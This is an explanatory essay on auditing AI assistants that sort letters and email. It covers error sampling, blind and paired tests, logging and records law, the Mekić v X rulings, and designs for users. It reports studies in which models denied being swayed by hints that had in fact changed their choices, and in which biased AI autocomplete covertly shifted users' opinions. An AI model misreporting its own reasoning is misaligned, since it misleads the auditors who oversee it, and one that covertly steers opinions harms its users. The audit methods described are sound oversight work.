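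Lawyers often check 2,399 documents, a habit that *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation". A sample of that size gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. In a pile of 10,000 letters, two points would be 200 letters, though the margin is much narrower when errors are rare. Grossman and Cormack warn that such a sample gives only a coarse estimate of recall, which "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

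The guarantee also lapses when the sorting changes. If the official finds three misfiled letters and rewrites the instructions to catch them, she needs to test the new instructions on a new sample, because she fitted them to the old one. A new sample is also necessary when a provider updates the model, which users may not notice.

### Checking categories and senders separately

An overall error rate is a poor measure of accuracy in small categories, as the State Department's second check of its cables showed. Auditors can address this by drawing a separate sample from each category. They can also record where each misfiled item belonged, because some mix-ups do far more harm than others.

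Showing that every pile has a low error rate takes many more checks than showing it for one. If an auditor checks 299 randomly chosen items from one pile and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the pile's error rate is below 1%. If she makes the same claim about each of ten piles, using independent samples, she has up to a 40% chance of being wrong about at least one. To be 95% confident about all ten together, she needs 528 error-free checks in each pile, or 5,280 in total.

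An office that is only choosing a cut-off can avoid most of this extra work. It lists the possible cut-offs and sets a limit on missed items in advance. It then tests the cut-off that sets aside the fewest letters, moves to stricter ones until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that each test can use the ordinary 95% standard. The chances of error don't add up, because the office goes wrong only if the first cut-off that is truly too strict passes its test.

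Sampling by sender can reveal more than sampling by category. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 letters are from small charities, and the assistant should have forwarded 50 of them. A random sample of 300 letters will contain one or two of these errors on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. The official could instead match the senders' names against the charity register and read all 100 letters, which takes a little over three hours. But she has to think of checking small charities first, and this check would not show whether the assistant treats another group badly.

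### Hiding the label from the checker

Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the earlier label to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Investigators put blinders on Hans and used questioners who didn't know the answers, and found that he had been picking up the answers from his questioners. Reviewers who can see or guess the earlier label may likewise repeat it, and the resulting estimate can then be wrong by any amount. The policy experts and crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's labels inflated its scores in this way.

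If every letter in the sample comes from the "campaign" folder, the checker knows what the assistant decided even with the label hidden. Mixing in letters from other folders prevents this, and checking those letters also helps to estimate recall.

Blind checkers make mistakes too. Grossman and Cormack consider 65% recall and 65% precision a good result under research conditions, because it is roughly what one expert would score if a second expert marked the work. An assistant that disagrees with a blind checker about a third of the relevant letters may therefore be no worse than a colleague. To find out, the ministry can have a second person label part of the sample and check whether the two people disagree as often as the assistant and the first checker do.

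The sampling calculation is correct only if checkers never miss an error. If they spot only 70% of the misfiled letters they read, 300 checks that find no errors put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.4% rather than 1%. Blinding also can't correct a misunderstanding that checkers share with the assistant, such as a belief that any letter based on a template must come from a campaign.

### Changing one detail, in both directions

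A paired test measures whether a particular detail affects the label. The ministry could have the assistant sort 100 letters from charities, along with copies that carry a company's letterhead. The copies may read oddly, which could itself change the label, so the ministry should also run the reverse test, putting charity letterheads on copies of 100 letters from companies. Suppose "campaign" labels fall from 30 to 18 when charities' letters carry company letterheads, and rise from 10 to 22 when companies' letters carry charity letterheads. The letterhead is then the likely cause, because both numbers would have risen if odd letters were just more likely to get the label.

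Even this version can miss a bias that appears only under pressure. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues describe a test for this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (February 2026). A model makes the same choice three times, once without a hint, once with a hint favouring option A, and once with the same hint favouring option B. In an unbiased model, the two hints should have equal and opposite effects.

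Blandfort and colleagues tried this with five families of models on three sets of questions, including one about which of two groups of people to save from death. The hints were usually a single sentence, such as a claim that people in a survey preferred one group. On average they moved the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the set. On two of the sets, the hints had clearly unequal effects in about 40% of the cases where the model had seemed neutral without a hint. On the third, where neutrality was harder to define, the figure was 9%. Some hints moved the model away from the option they supported.

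In a small trial, GPT-5.2 had to decide which of two queues to treat first after a disaster. One held patients who had come by private ambulance from Crestwood Hills, a residential community, and the other held people who had walked from a bus station.

| Hint in the question | Ambulance patients first | Bus station patients first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 47% |
| The head of emergency medicine prefers the ambulance patients | 12% | 88% |
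| The head of emergency medicine prefers the bus station patients | 19% | 81% |

Either hint shifted the model's choices towards the patients from the bus station. In a test without hints, it would have appeared even-handed. The percentages won't apply to a current email assistant, because they come from one older model that had its reasoning switched off and chose between groups instead of filing anything. An unequal effect also isn't always a fault, since a hospital might want a model that resists favouring wealthy patients.

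The design suits sorting because assistants receive hints all the time, in users' instructions and in the mail itself. The ministry could sort the same letters with no hint, then with a note that letters from charities had been the most useful so far, and then with the same note about companies. It should also test the effect of adding examples of past filing. On the two sets where the researchers compared the same models with and without reasoning, examples of earlier choices had more than three times as much effect with reasoning switched on, because the models tended to treat the examples as a hidden rule.

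Auditors can vary the wording too. They take letters that people have judged urgent, produce a politer version of each by a fixed method, and count how many the assistant no longer marks as urgent. If none of 300 randomly chosen letters loses its label, the share of all such letters that would lose it is probably below 1%, though only for the kind of rewording tested. All these tests find only the biases that someone thought to look for.

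### Sorting the same letters again

The ministry can also run the same 10,000 letters through the assistant again with the categories in reverse order, or through another company's model, and count the letters that change category. This test requires no theory about who might be at a disadvantage. The ministry must first repeat the sorting with nothing changed, because models don't always give the same answer twice. When Blandfort and colleagues repeated their questions without hints, the models' overall preferences shifted by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Individual answers could have changed more often than that, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in a total.

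In a hypothetical audit, 150 letters change category when the ministry repeats the sorting unaltered, and 700 change when it reverses the order of the category list. The order therefore accounts for roughly 550 of the 700 changes. If 500 of the 700 letters moved into "campaign" and 200 moved out, the new order alone added 300 letters to that category.

Re-sorting the letters takes computing time but hardly any staff time, so the ministry can repeat it whenever the model or the instructions change. The letters that change category are good ones for a person to read. A letter that stays in the same category may still be misfiled, because different models often make the same mistakes.

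### Testing the categories

None of these methods will reveal that the scheme lacks a category, because they all use the assistant's categories. To test the scheme, two or more people need to read a random sample and write down their own categories before they see the assistant's. They then compare their categories with the assistant's and, where one has no match, check where the assistant put those items. Policy experts who worked without GPT-4's list found a missing category, civil society advocacy, this way.

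A sample of 300 items has a 95% chance of including at least one from a category that makes up 1% of the collection. A reader may not recognize a new category from one item, so auditing rare subjects requires a larger sample or a reader who knows the field.

Software can score a scheme without human readers. Mukku, Nanda and Pyati (2026), in *TaxCE*, a paper by three Amazon researchers from August 2026, describe a system that builds category schemes from customer feedback and scores them. It first extracts short passages that each make one point. It then converts the passages and the categories into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and calculates three scores out of 100:

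- exclusivity, which is higher when the categories overlap less in meaning
- exhaustivity, the percentage of passages that are close enough to at least one category (a similarity of 0.65 or more)
- granularity, the average similarity between each passage and its closest category.

Mukku and colleagues tested schemes for categorizing product reviews, complaints about financial companies and technical questions. When a language model proposed a scheme on its own, exhaustivity was 48 to 55, so about half of the passages had no close category. Grouping similar passages beforehand raised exhaustivity to 55 to 60, and the full TaxCE system reached 77 to 81. The model working alone also produced the categories that overlapped the most.

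TaxCE has an advantage in this comparison because it revises its schemes until they reach set scores on these same measures, and because the passages used to judge every scheme come from its own extraction step. The scores also depend on the software that measures similarity. The US consumer finance regulator had already drawn up official categories for the complaints, but Mukku and colleagues left a comparison with those for later. Three people who rated the schemes did prefer TaxCE's, giving them 4.4 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.5 for the best rival they rated.

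A low exhaustivity score is a useful warning, but a high one is less informative because every passage counts equally. A scheme that omits a subject found in 1% of the passages loses at most one percentage point, even if that subject is the danger to patients. People with a stake in the material still have to judge which omissions matter.

### What a log has to hold

Most of these checks need a record of how the assistant sorted each item. If the log contains only the final label, an auditor can count errors but not trace their causes.

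| Log entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Version of the category scheme, with definitions and order | To judge a label by the rules in force at the time |
| Full prompt, including any examples | To repeat the sorting |
| Model, version and date | To find everything that a faulty version sorted |
| The part of the item that the model received | To see whether the model had the relevant page |
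| Label and runner-up | To find the close calls |
| Action that followed | To learn whether anyone could still have seen the item |
| Later changes, and who made them | To tell the assistant's labels from people's corrections |

The fourth entry would matter for a tool like the one at the Department of Veterans Affairs, because an auditor who read a whole contract might see an obvious error in a label that the model had based on only the opening pages. Without the last entry, an office that corrects labels as it goes will later credit the assistant with corrections that staff made.

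A model's own explanation is a poor substitute for these entries. Blandfort and colleagues asked models afterwards whether anything in the question was meant to influence them. In 78% of the cases where a hint had backfired, the model identified the hint but denied that it had affected the choice. An office can store such explanations, but an auditor learns more by running the item again with one thing changed. Companies withdraw old models, so rerunning an item may be impossible years later, and the runner-up may then be the only remaining sign that the decision was close.

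Logs of this kind take little storage compared with the letters. Privacy is the bigger concern, because a log of tags such as "frequent complainer" can harm people if it leaks or if staff consult it for other purposes. An office can reduce this risk by restricting access to the log and setting a date to delete it. If the office deletes the letters before the log, auditors can still see how the assistant sorted them but can't check whether it sorted them correctly.

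### When the log is a federal record

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026 as memorandum AC 11.2026, advises US agencies on which of these materials they must keep. Under the Act, recorded information becomes a federal record if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and keeps it, or ought to keep it, as evidence of what the agency did or for the information in it. An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the archives have approved, but it needs no such approval to destroy anything else.

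The National Archives says that whether AI material counts as a record depends on how the agency uses it, such as by relying on it in a decision, circulating it or putting it into the agency's own systems.

| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or put to official use | Kept for one employee's convenience |
| Output | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Never acted on |
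| Audit trail | Captured and used, for example in an investigation | Merely kept inside the AI tool |

The memorandum covers five common uses of AI (research, summarizing, drafting, meeting notes and revising), but not sorting. The closest example concerns requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government documents. An agency may require staff to keep in each case file the prompts they used to search for records with an AI tool, because the agency may later have to describe the search in a sworn statement.

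Suppose a US agency had consulted the public, and a charity later asked why its letter went into the "campaign" pile. The letter would normally be a record. The tag probably would be too, if the agency had saved it in its own system and staff had used it to decide what to read. The prompt is less certain to be one, and the AI's second-choice tag may never have left the AI company's servers. If an official had pasted the letters into a chatbot to plan her own reading and saved nothing, the agency could call the exchange a personal convenience. The charity could reply that she relied on the result when she left its letter unread. The memorandum does not settle whether skipping a letter counts as acting on a label.

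Even a record may not last long. An agency can destroy a record it needs for less than 180 days once it has no further use for it, unless it must keep the record for legal or financial reasons. It can also destroy an "intermediary" record, which is used to create another record, once that other record exists. An agency might treat a table of tags as intermediary and delete it after writing a summary of the responses. An investigation can turn an audit trail into a record, but the trail may be gone before anyone suspects an error.

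Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies that create no records of their AI use in effect shield their decisions from oversight. Some limit on record-keeping is defensible, since few people would want the government to keep every query an employee typed and then ignored. The National Archives also require agencies' policies to allow proper scrutiny by Congress and to protect the rights of people affected. An agency could take this as grounds for logging any sorting that decides whose letters staff read, but each agency makes that judgement for itself. The memorandum deals only with the Federal Records Act, so a court could still order an agency to preserve a log for a lawsuit.

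### Which sorting deserves which checks

The checks an office should pay for depend mainly on whether it can undo a wrong label and whether anyone outside would notice one.

| Sorting | Likely cost of a wrong label | Checks worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| Tabs in a personal inbox | Usually a delay | A regular look through the other tabs |
| Letters to a consultation | An argument that nobody reads | 300 random checks, every letter from known small charities, and a scheme that people build unaided |
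| Records due for destruction | Permanent loss | Blind samples from each class before deletion, and a full log |
| Urgent claims for housing support | Weeks without help | A person who reads every "low priority" claim, and paired tests before use |

Sampling measures errors but corrects very few of them. If 100 of the 10,000 letters are misfiled, 300 checks will find three on average, and the other 97 will stay misfiled until the ministry sorts the pile again or reads all of it. Reading everything makes more sense for small piles. An office with 500 claims in its "low priority" pile would need about 225 clean checks to be 95% sure that it had misfiled fewer than five. It could read the rest in about nine more hours and correct every error it found.

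A person with one inbox gains little from statistics, because she cares about a single notice from the school and sampling can't rule out that it went to the wrong tab. The provider is better placed to run blind, paired and re-sorting tests, since it can spread their cost over all its users. An office that buys the assistant can ask for the results, but it still has to sample the letters the assistant sets aside, because the provider doesn't know which ones that office must not miss.

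## What users and the people sorted can be told

An audit gives an office an error rate, but a charity can't learn from it that its letter went into the campaign pile. An official who relies on the sorting needs to know where to look for what she has missed. The charity needs to know that the assistant set its letter aside, why, and whom to ask for a correction. European law gives some people in the charity's position a right to this information, and a researcher in Amsterdam has tested how far that right extends.

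### A right to reasons for demotion

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry other people's content. Article 17, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, applies to hosting services, meaning those that store what users provide. If such a service removes or demotes a user's post, it must send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" by the time the restriction starts. The statement has to cover

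- what the service did and, where relevant, for how long
- the facts it relied on
- whether it used automated means to find the post or make the decision
- which law or contract term the post supposedly breaks, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The duty applies only when the service acts because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. If a feed ranks a post low because software predicts that few people will enjoy it, the author gets no statement, even if the post loses just as many readers. Instagram's limit on political posts was a borderline case. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) mentions that the European Commission was investigating whether Instagram and Facebook had complied with Article 17 when they demoted political content.

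### Mekić v X

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal researcher, posted on X about an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. He wrote in Dutch that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would soon be scanned to find a relatively small number of criminals. He linked to a news article about criticism of the plan whose headline contained the word "kinderporno" (child pornography). X's software flagged the post as possible child exploitation and kept his account and posts out of search results.

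X didn't tell Mekić about the restriction. He learned of it from other users who couldn't find him, and on 13 October he asked X for its data on the restriction. Three days later X reviewed the post, realised its mistake and lifted the restriction, again without telling him. In November it answered his request by pointing to parts of its privacy policy. It didn't confirm which post was responsible until January 2024, after he had gone to court. X also said it had safeguards to avoid restricting journalists and researchers, though by its own account Mekić was a journalist writing a doctorate on automated decision-making.

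He brought two cases and won most of both. On 4 July 2024 the Amsterdam district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) ruled on his request for data under the EU's data protection law (GDPR). X argued that the decision to restrict Mekić wasn't automated because people had chosen the software's settings. The court found that no person had taken part in the decision. It also found that the restriction could affect him significantly, which is a condition of the right to an explanation, because he used the account to promote himself professionally and a link to child abuse could lead to a report to an American organisation and even to his being refused entry to the United States. X denied making such a report, and the court saw too little evidence that it had.

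The court accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated, but faulted X for not informing Mekić. X had one month to hand over his data or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. The data included the labels and reputation scores for his account, and the entries about it in Guano, X's internal log of actions taken on accounts. Mekić had no right to the algorithm. He also got no information about blacklists, because he couldn't show that he was on one.

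On 5 July the same court ruled on his other claims, including the missing statement of reasons. X argued that Article 17 covered only restrictions on particular posts, and that it had restricted a whole account. The court answered, in a translation given in Techdirt's *DSA Ruling*, that hiding the account also hides the posts. It found X's messages to Mekić too vague or incomplete, but didn't order a new explanation because he had learned the reasons during the case. He received $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the days of the restriction. The European Audiovisual Observatory called the two judgments "a resounding victory for platform user rights".

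X then released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the full notes section by section. X could not explain why showing Mekić the labels on his own account would help anyone evade its systems, so it lost on nearly everything, including the labels for moderation, advertising and spam. The court let X withhold employees' names. It also let X give only the dates of automated actions, because the exact times reveal how fast its systems react, which could help people who run bots.

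The Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* that the court had applied the existing right of access without reinterpreting it. Even so, it took Mekić two and a half years to get the details of a five-day restriction.

Unlike most people, he also knew the law and had followers who noticed that he was missing. Leerssen points out that anyone can check whether an account has disappeared by typing its name into a search box, but it is much harder to prove that a feed shows someone's posts to fewer people. A tenant who suspects that a housing office has put her letter at the bottom of its queue can't check at all.

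### Whether explanations help bad actors

Forum moderators have long shadow banned trolls, which means hiding their posts without telling them. A troll who knows about a ban opens a new account, but one who just gets no replies may get bored and leave. Techdirt therefore thinks Article 17 destroys a useful tool, and calls the statement it requires a "hey, troll, come yell at me" notice. Spammers could also use explanations to learn which words to avoid.

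Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) answered this objection in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an unpaid expert opinion for the appeal. They argued that the Guano notes record what the system did, not how it reached its decision, and that nobody would be surprised to learn that X looks for the word "kinderporno". Reconstructing the detection rules would take a large number of cases, and the rules might change before anyone had collected enough. Users can also test for many restrictions themselves, for example by searching for their own posts.

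Irion and colleagues also cite X's figures for the Netherlands from October 2024 to March 2025 to show that X can seldom justify secrecy by the need to prevent crime. X took 1,506 actions on legal grounds and about 4.53 million under its own terms. But about 4.42 million of the actions, or 97%, were against spam and manipulation of the platform, where opponents are most likely to adapt. Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers a lot of spam but not a network of fake political accounts.

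The appeal court handled the objection sensibly in its treatment of the times and the labels, because it made X show what harm each detail could do. The same test works for office mail. If a ministry tells a charity that its letter went into the campaign pile because it added nothing to a template, the charity can adapt only by adding something, which is what the ministry wants. But if the ministry explains that the assistant looks for a particular phrase, campaigners can delete the phrase.

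### Explaining an automated decision

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which didn't adequately explain the result. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked what that means in practice.

On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in case C-203/22 that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in an automated credit assessment. The person assessed must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over an algorithm isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell the person how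 far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

When an assistant sorts people, telling them what would have changed the result is particularly useful. Suppose a housing office's assistant marks a claim "low priority". The office could tell the claimant, "Your form gave no eviction date. With a date in the next 30 days, the assistant would have marked your claim urgent." She then knows both the reason and what to send. To find this out, the office can run the claim again with a date added, as in a paired test. Asking the model for its reasons is less reliable, since models often report that a detail had no influence when it did.

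A single explanation of this kind can still mislead. If the assistant would also have marked the claim urgent had the letter sounded more desperate, the office has told the claimant about a sensible rule and left out a bad one.

### Why most sorting falls outside both rules

Article 17 hardly applies to the sorting of private mail. The DSA's recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), exclude email and private messaging from the definition of online platforms because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. Article 17 could still cover some web-based email, since it applies to all hosting services and some such email may count as hosting under the recitals. But moving a school's newsletter to Promotions doesn't imply that the school broke a law or a contract, so Article 17 doesn't require giving the school reasons. It also doesn't cover a ministry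 that sorts its own post, because the ministry isn't providing a hosting service to the people who write to it.

The right to an explanation covers the same decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR, which are fully automated and significantly affect individuals. The charities can't use it because they aren't individuals, and most email tabs don't affect anyone enough to qualify. An office can also say that a person made the final decision, though the SCHUFA ruling may weaken this defence if caseworkers never check the cases labelled "low priority". Someone who uses an assistant purely for personal mail isn't bound by the GDPR, but the company that provides the assistant is.

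The ordinary right of access is wider, because it doesn't depend on a significant decision. The Amsterdam rulings treat labels on a person's account as that person's data, so a tenant could probably ask a housing office for the tags it has stored about her. But she has to ask for them, and she has no reason to if she doesn't know she was sorted.

An office can tell people more than the law requires. The ministry could send everyone in the campaign pile an automatic reply that says how it filed their letter and asks them to respond if the letter makes a point of its own. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 letters in the pile are from charities and were misfiled. If half of these charities reply, along with 5% of the other 3,960 senders, the official has 218 letters to read, 20 of them misfiled. A random sample of 218 would contain about two. These reply rates are guesses, and no published trial seems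 to have tested such a notice. Small charities without policy staff may be the least likely to reply, and a campaign could tell all its supporters to claim that their letters were original.

### Why a warning doesn't protect the user

A provider could tell the user that its assistant sorts her mail and may be biased, and leave her to allow for the bias. The best recent evidence against relying on such warnings comes from two experiments on AI writing assistants, with 2,582 participants, that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Participants wrote short essays in an online editor. For some of them, an AI that the researchers had instructed to favour one side suggested how to continue.

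In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote about standardized tests in education. Some saw AI autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less.

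In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the AI leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on the other two. Participants' opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's didn't. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote didn't reduce the shift, nor did telling others straight afterwards. Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought them reasonable and balanced.

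The study doesn't show that every kind of disclosure fails. It measured only short-term effects and didn't establish why opinions moved. Writing an argument may change someone's mind in a way that reading a sorted inbox does not. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better alongside each biased suggestion. Still, the result fits the experiment with crowdworkers, who adopted suggested labels about as often when told that the labels came from AI.

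Users also can't tell from a warning such as "this assistant may misfile important emails" which emails they should open. The people in the writing experiments could at least see the text they were supposed to distrust.

### Five designs for the user

More useful designs give the user something to inspect or decide. Few have direct evidence behind them, and most of what follows comes from research on related tasks.

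Before an assistant sorts two hundred reports, it could show the user its themes and ask her to change them. This takes little effort and happens before any report is hidden. But the policy experts who received GPT-4's list of topics rarely added their own, so the user should write down a few categories before she sees the assistant's. No published experiment appears to have tested this order with an AI assistant for email or documents.

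**Asking about borderline items.** The State Department's test on cables from 1997 provides some evidence for this design. Reading the 36% of cables that the model was unsure about would have caught 83% of those that reviewers wanted to keep secret and the model hadn't marked as exempt. The model was confident about the rest, so this design would have missed them. The design also depends on a good measure of doubt. When models labelled toxic comments, they reported much the same confidence whether they had the right definition or the wrong one. An assistant might therefore do better to ask about items that change category when it sorts them twice.

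**Listing what the assistant set aside.** Spam folders and Promotions tabs already do this, but most people seldom look in the spam folder. Looking can help, as it did when the researchers moved campaign emails out of spam in Gmail, though doing so didn't help in Outlook or Yahoo. A short list at the end of the morning brief might get more attention than a separate folder, but this too seems untested. A list of subject lines also hides some mistakes. For example, few people would have picked out the subject line of the parking warning that Gmail's AI Inbox found.

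**Mixing in a few random items.** Suppose an assistant sets aside 90 emails a day, of which 1% matter, and adds three of them, chosen at random, to the emails it shows. In 30 days the user will see 90 of the 2,700 emails set aside. On average, these will include 0.9 of the 27 important ones, with a 60% chance of including at least one. This method recovers very few important emails, but it gives her regular evidence about what is being set aside that doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement. Expedia's random hotel lists show that companies can use this method to measure their own rankings. There seems to be no study of whether it keeps email users alert or merely annoys them.

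**Letting users write the rules.** Kagi's users can already write their own rules. The evidence on how well models follow such rules is mixed. In the tests on toxic comments, models given definitions and examples still made most of their original mistakes, but the choice of definition changed how many comments they flagged. Users may not foresee how their wording will affect the sorting. An assistant could help by applying a new rule to last month's mail and showing which emails would move, so that a parent who writes "anything from school is important" can see whether this includes the football club. No trial of such a preview seems to exist either.

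### The cost of looking

People use an assistant because they don't want to look at everything, so a design that displays every label may make them do the work the assistant had saved them. Suppose an assistant receives 100 emails, shows ten and sets aside 90. Suppose also that the user needs ten seconds to consider an email with its label and the reason for it, and two seconds to glance at a sender and subject line. These times are invented but plausible.

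| What the user checks each day | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Every label, with its reason | 17 minutes |
| Sender and subject of the 90 emails set aside | 3 minutes |
| Five borderline emails | 50 seconds |
| Three random emails | 30 seconds |

Without an assistant, she could skim all 100 senders and subject lines in a little over three minutes. Checking every label would take her five times as long, and reading the list of emails set aside would save her almost no time. The objection is therefore right about full disclosure and also counts against a daily list. It is much weaker against showing her the borderline and random emails, which together take under a minute and a half.

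Those two designs work best together. The assistant decides which emails are borderline, so it will never ask about a mistake it made confidently. Random selection gives such a mistake the same chance of appearing as any other email in the pile.

A list is more worthwhile when its names are informative. The official could skim the senders of all 4,000 campaign letters in a little over two hours, and many of the forty misfiled charities would stand out by name. The objection about workload is even weaker in a housing office. If caseworkers must consider every claim, reading the ones marked "low priority" is part of their job, and the assistant was only supposed to change the order in which they read them.
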